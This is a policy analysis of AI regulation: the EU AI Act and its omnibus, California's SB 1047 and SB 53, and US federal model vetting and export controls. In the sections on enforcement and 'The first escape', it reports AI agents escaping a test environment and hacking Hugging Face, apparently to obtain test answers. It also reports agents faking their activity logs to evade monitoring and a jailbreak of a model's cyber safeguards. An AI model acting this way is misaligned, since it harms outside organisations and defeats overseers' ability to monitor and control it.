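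A rejected applicant gets much less. She can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and can complain to the authority, but the Act gives her no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, citing discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as one example. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive does not include discrimination among the kinds of damage it covers, so the applicant has to rely on national law.

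### The chapter that lawmakers added

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the member states' governments adopted their position on the Act, according to European Sources Online, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. ChatGPT could write poems, code and medical advice, so it did not fit a list of uses. In the final weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the underlying models to self-regulation, but the December 2023 deal included binding duties for the models' developers.

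The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train (*General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, given in the Commission's *Article 51*, is meant to identify models with "high impact capabilities". The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

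*Article 55* gives developers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these brief duties into procedures. Developers may follow it or show that they comply in another way. Its Safety and Security chapter lists loss of control among the four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model might cause loss of control by deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

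A signatory has to test for such tendencies, state in advance which levels of risk it would accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. It also has to report on the model to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. If a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems, the signatory has five days to report it. These are serious commitments, but each company largely decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

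The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

| Marker | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Official rationale | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm, including loss of control |
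| Thing regulated | A system with an intended purpose | A model |
| Trigger | Sale or first use for a listed purpose | 10²⁵ FLOP or a decision by the Commission, plus a place on the EU market |
| Remedy | Correction, withdrawal, recall, fines | The same, plus official evaluation of the model |

The first column fits the product framing throughout, even though most of the duties apply before anyone is harmed. The second fits the successor framing in what is regulated and partly in the rationale, which includes loss of control alongside more ordinary dangers. The remedy does not fit, because a developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, but may release the model without waiting for permission.

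### What the omnibus changed

The seller of the recruitment tool doesn't have to do any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change was proposed in November 2025 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

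| Change | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|
| Rules for listed uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late | Sellers and users of these systems |
| Rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year late | Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts |
| Machinery moves to its own safety law | Machine manufacturers |
| AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people | Makers of regulated products |
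| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for "small mid-caps" | Firms with up to about 750 employees |
| A ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 | The people depicted |

Most of the gains went to business. For a mid-sized firm with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3.6 million, because the lower of the two limits now applies. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade group for app developers, welcomes the omnibus for addressing several of its members' concerns. Job applicants and borrowers, however, will wait longer for protection. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. Machinery makers will still face AI requirements,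 since the Commission has to write equivalent ones into the machinery law by August 2028.

Some people could wait even longer. If a company puts its recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole", according to *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*. How much it exempts depends on which changes regulators count as significant, since software companies retrain and update their products all the time, whereas a manufacturer may sell the same lift for a decade.

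The duties for developers of the largest models were not delayed. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, as scheduled. The EU has thus begun to enforce its rules for these models, which it added to the Act late, while postponing the product rules it started with.

### One model, many purposes

The term "intended purpose" works well for a pacemaker. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces the term to product-safety law and points out that it fits ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT has no specific purpose.

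An employer might rank job applicants by pasting 200 CVs into a general chatbot whose maker didn't intend it for hiring. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that turns a general system to a high-risk use can become its provider, so the employer could face the duties of a software manufacturer, including conformity assessment. The omnibus obliges the original maker to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a restriction in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with duties it has no practical way to fulfil.

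AI agents make classification harder. An agent told to fill a vacancy might write the advertisement, choose who sees it, rank the applications and book interviews. Targeting job advertisements and ranking applications are high-risk uses, but booking interviews is not. The agent may decide on these steps only after it has started. It may also hand some of them to other agents, which Interface notes increases the number of parties who might be responsible for a mistake. The Act's functional definition of an AI system covers agents, but the omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for what notified bodies are qualified to inspect, in the category for technologies that no other code covers.

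Which authority supervises an AI system also depends on whether the same company built the system and its underlying model. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office in Brussels would supervise the tool. If a start-up sold an identical tool based on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise it, even though the risk to applicants would be the same. The AI Office would still supervise the model.

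### Does the Act reach into the laboratory?

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). National authorities were further behind, and by March only eight of the 27 member states had named the contact point due the previous August, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

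The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

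Two incidents over the summer have become the Act's first real test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman told developers to get their models under control and said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The enforcement reported so far in these cases has been limited to inquiries. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies, and that the AI Office sent them formal requests after judging the documents they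 had volunteered insufficient.

The companies have a plausible defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, these provisions place such models outside the Act. Constantin reports that lawyers make the same argument about the summer's tests. Soares (2026) finds in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts are doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend.

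The Commission has answers, some stronger than others. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could describe what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do, and these agents were supposed to stay inside. The Commission's best argument is that once a developer has put a model on sale in the EU, it is hard to describe further tests of that model as taking place before it reaches the market.

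That argument doesn't help with a model that never goes on sale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a developer's purely internal use of its own model can be exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. However, this applies only if the developer has built the model into a system that it supplies to others or puts into service, and the Act defines putting into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". The Act would therefore probably cover a powerful model that writes code for engineers in Paris, but probably not the same model if it did that work only in San Francisco, even if it was helping to build its successor.

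The remedies have a similar limit. Withdrawing a model from the European market would cost its developer money, but it would not stop the developer from running risky tests in California. Even the new ban on sexual images applies when a company sells or someone uses a system that generates them, and according to the preamble, the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical capability.

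### Is the Act incoherent?

Leicht rejects the product model for AI in general and uses the Act as his example of the confusion that model causes. He objects that one system can face general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at the same time, and he expects these requirements to multiply as systems become more general. A hospital diagnostic tool built on a large language model, for example, has to satisfy medical-device law and the Act's high-risk rules. The language model itself falls under the Act's general-purpose chapter, and the patients' records fall under data-protection law.

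Lawmakers have partly conceded the point. Besides moving machinery out, the omnibus requires the Commission, by August 2027, to limit the Act's requirements wherever product laws already give equal protection. It also lets inspectors who want to work under several laws submit a single application.

But overlap alone doesn't make a law incoherent. Whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends on the jobs, the applicants and how an employer uses the scores, and the developer of the underlying model can't check all that. A model's ability to break into computers is the same in every application built on it. If 5,000 companies use the model, one test by the developer takes far less work than separate tests by each company, and most of the companies wouldn't know how to run one. On this view, the two halves of the Act put each duty on the company best placed to carry it out, much as aviation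 law separates the engine maker's duties from the airline's.

This defence is convincing for the division of duties. It works less well for the employer with the chatbot, who takes on a manufacturer's duties but lacks the knowledge to meet them, and it fails for the model that stays in the laboratory. Both halves of the Act take the market as their starting point, an approach borrowed from product law. Lawmakers could correct this by making the duties for the largest models begin with the training run, whether or not the developer plans to sell anything, without changing the rules for recruitment tools. The EU would still have little power over a company that trained and used such a model entirely abroad, unless it also wanted European customers.

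## What did California's SB 1047 and SB 53 settle?

In 2024, California's legislature tried to make developers' duties begin with the training run. State senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

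### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, while the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing power had halved, a training run that once cost $150 million would have cost $75 million and would no longer have been covered.

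SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing how the model would be tested and when it would be shut down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have gone ahead. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

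The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

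Much of SB 1047 applied negligence law to AI developers. It required them to take "reasonable care", and a court could compare their precautions with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. Other provisions treated the model as something that might act on its own. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Critical harm also included damage from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

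The shutdown duty is harder to assign to either framing, because factory machines also have emergency stops and nobody expects them to escape. But SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to stop training, which is useful mainly if a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. The duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, including open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

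Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three advocacy groups that supported the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill even though it had itself warned of human extinction, so a company's view of the danger did not predict which side it took.

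### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted most of the bill's premises. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought the state might have to act alone if Congress took no action. He objected mainly to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

Governor Newsom argued that SB 1047 focused on a model's size and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. His reasoning belongs to the product framing, in which rules depend on how a system is used. The EU's list of high-risk uses follows the same reasoning.

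The objection is weaker than it sounds. SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, once per model, so a start-up using someone else's model to suggest recipes would have had none. And if the danger is that a model escapes control, its intended use matters much less. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal OpenAI test, and no hospital or bank was relying on them.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, in which case the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". This is a better argument, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. But it supports a wider law, not the narrower one implied by his complaint about basic functions.

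Mowshowitz thought Newsom exaggerated the burden. His commentary *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* described the safeguards as mostly a duty to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This describes the paperwork fairly, but it leaves out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the threat of damages, both of which companies had more reason to fear.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to advise on frontier models. Their 2025 study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and leave people unprotected if it waits. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions,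 but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The evidence then helps lawmakers decide what to do next.

Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents.

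The law defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
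- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
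| Before training | Security, safety protocol, ability to shut down | Nothing specific to the training run |
| Before release | Risk assessment; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Transparency report |
| Internal use | The same ban as for release, except for training and evaluation | Risk summaries for the state |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
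| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, advisers and officers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Computing clusters | Checks on customers, ability to cut them off | None |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, penalties linked to the cost of training | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

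### Did the product framing win?

Many accounts treat SB 53 as a retreat. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it at the expense of safety and liability provisions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but not to prove that they can carry them out. These criticisms may seem to show that California had stopped treating AI as something that might escape human control and settled for treating it as a product.

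Although SB 53 is the milder law, its stated rationale is closer to the successor framing. SB 1047's opening findings focus on AI that could "be used to create novel threats", such as weapons, while SB 53's findings name loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. Both bills regulate models and use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 looked at a model's size and ignored its use, but SB 53, which he signed, does the same.

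SB 53 omitted SB 1047's release ban and shutdown duty, the measures that suited the successor framing. It also omitted the claim for damages against careless developers, which is the standard remedy of product law. If the product framing had won, that claim should have been the last provision dropped. The companies' preference for disclosure over legal liability explains the result better than either framing does.

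SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to promise as little as possible. It lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for the precautions, and it penalises a company that breaks its own framework. Publishing the frameworks may counteract this by letting customers and journalists compare companies' promises. The $1 million fine probably won't have much effect, since it is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

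Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower rules, as Winshell describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The rules may not cover an engineer who trains models and discovers a serious danger, because managing such risks is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

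### The first escape

About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to their test. SB 53's definition seems to describe this kind of event, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of them triggered the law.

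The reason is a second definition, that of a "critical safety incident," which includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but only once that harm has occurred. So a developer must plan for a model that evades its control, but if one does, it may not have to tell the state until someone gets hurt.

The state could have answered differently. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and KQED notes that it had told them to do so, but not to break into another company's servers. In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which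 looks a lot like deception to avoid monitoring.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case on reporting, because the bill's 72-hour reporting duty had no exception for tests, although OpenAI could have disputed that the attack made a critical harm more likely. The annual audit might have helped most, because the auditor would have had to assess OpenAI's internal controls and could have seen unredacted documents. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

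The other provisions would probably have made less difference. The ban on unreasonably risky use exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. An off switch probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The caption of the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older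 than SB 53. But an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still matter in the case.

Bonta's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This applies the product framing to a loss of control, which makes sense in court, where the state needs to show that the defendant was careless. But the complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it quotes current and former staff who fear an "irreversible loss of control".

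People outside the government have little way to tell how well SB 53 is working. The summaries of internal risks are confidential, and the state's first public report on incidents, with anonymised totals, is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California is reconsidering much of what the veto of SB 1047 seemed to settle. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, wider incident reporting and kill switches, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. SB 813, the scheme for accrediting private auditors, is now law, but audits under it are voluntary. Bonta and a state senator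 have gone further, introducing a bill to slow AI development through what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits".

### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a similar path. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with text closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks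 and incident reports.

The federal government has tried to stop state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested using its powers against them, and Bonta and other attorneys general objected in a letter described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or an agency using power that Congress gave it.

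The case for one national rule is reasonable because a company will not train a separate frontier model for each state. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna don't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. But using the same model in every state also lets a company publish one framework for everybody, so overlapping disclosure laws are fairly cheap to comply with. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

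A weak national rule would be worse for anyone who fears loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom's verdict that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, California could not add the audits and kill switches that its agencies are now considering.

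## Has the United States begun to license AI models?

No general US rule requires developers to get permission before they release an AI model, and President Trump disclaimed any such requirement in his order on the subject. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. But the federal government forced two of the most capable American models off the market for almost three weeks in June, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. During those weeks Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use the two models, and it had to switch them off for Americans as well.

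### The June order

The Trump administration had prided itself on removing rules for AI developers until April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By early May, the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials, however, wanted early access to the models without any power to block a release.

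*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its predecessor had been evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The industry worried that voluntary review might become a licensing requirement. Phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly stopped a signing ceremony hours before it began. The version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

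The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as many press accounts have it, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' head start can last.

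Much of the order is about resilience. Agencies had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and distribute patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in May that such federal action was missing. But the order provides no new money, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

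### How three models waited for Washington

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for everyone. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality.

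Amazon researchers had prompted this by finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Sacks described the result as a functioning cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the jailbroken model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter.

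On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

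While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 government-approved customers. It called this a "short-term step" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and objected to making it the default. After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

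Officials have described their role in contradictory ways. When a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." Yet about a week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

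### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, through a private "is informed" letter. It had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. Lutnick's letter relied on the Act's power over emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

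It is far from clear that using a model is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the department might control. A model's parameters fit the law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, because the model runs on the company's servers. Some dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate. Lutnick's order went furthest in restricting this access, where its legal basis was weakest. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the controls before any court had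 ruled on them.

The June order's disclaimer did not prevent Lutnick from acting. The White House official told Axios that the order bars compulsory licensing, but the text provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the export-control power.

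### What a true licensing system would need

A general licensing requirement would need a statutory basis. The June order cites none, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit without one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, which is why Lutnick could act within days. Congress could also exempt a model regulator so that its rules kept pace with the technology, but developers would then lose an important protection against arbitrary decisions.

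A licensing system would still have to comply with the Constitution. The government would probably have to give a developer notice and a fair hearing before taking its licence away, which would be difficult if the benchmark were classified. The First Amendment is another obstacle, because courts are hostile to rules that require official permission to speak. Research papers clearly count as speech, but the law is unsettled on whether models do. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring licences to export encryption source code was unconstitutional, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. A licence requirement for publishing a model's parameters would probably be easier to challenge under the First Amendment than one for selling access to a closed model.

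The government can avoid many of these limits by acting as a customer. Tillipman compares the June framework to FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services that began as guidance for federal agencies. In practice, providers came to need the review to sell those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Agencies could likewise favour bidders whose models had gone through the NSA's process, and later require that process. Contractors would pass the requirement on to the developers that supply them. A developer could still refuse, but all the leading ones want federal business.

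### The framework nobody has published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies saw it the next day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, companies still did not know who in the government would review their models, and the framework had no standard for reporting incidents publicly. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to do so.

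Secrecy makes sense for test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy with the secrecy, and critics warn that it lets the federal government quietly decide who gets a head start.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. This is odd for a policy against misuse, since open models are the hardest to control once released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, argues that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation was never going to work on Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right about China, but the exemption also covers American developers,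 and it gives a company that dislikes government review a reason to publish its model's parameters. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Two weeks after the government took down its rival's models, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, so its consent doesn't show that it felt free to refuse. The left-leaning think tank worries that a president could secretly give one party early access to a powerful model before an election. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the June order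 set up involuntary licensing labeled as voluntary.

The best evidence for the critics comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. In July he tied the voluntary framework to a threat of compulsion, telling a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

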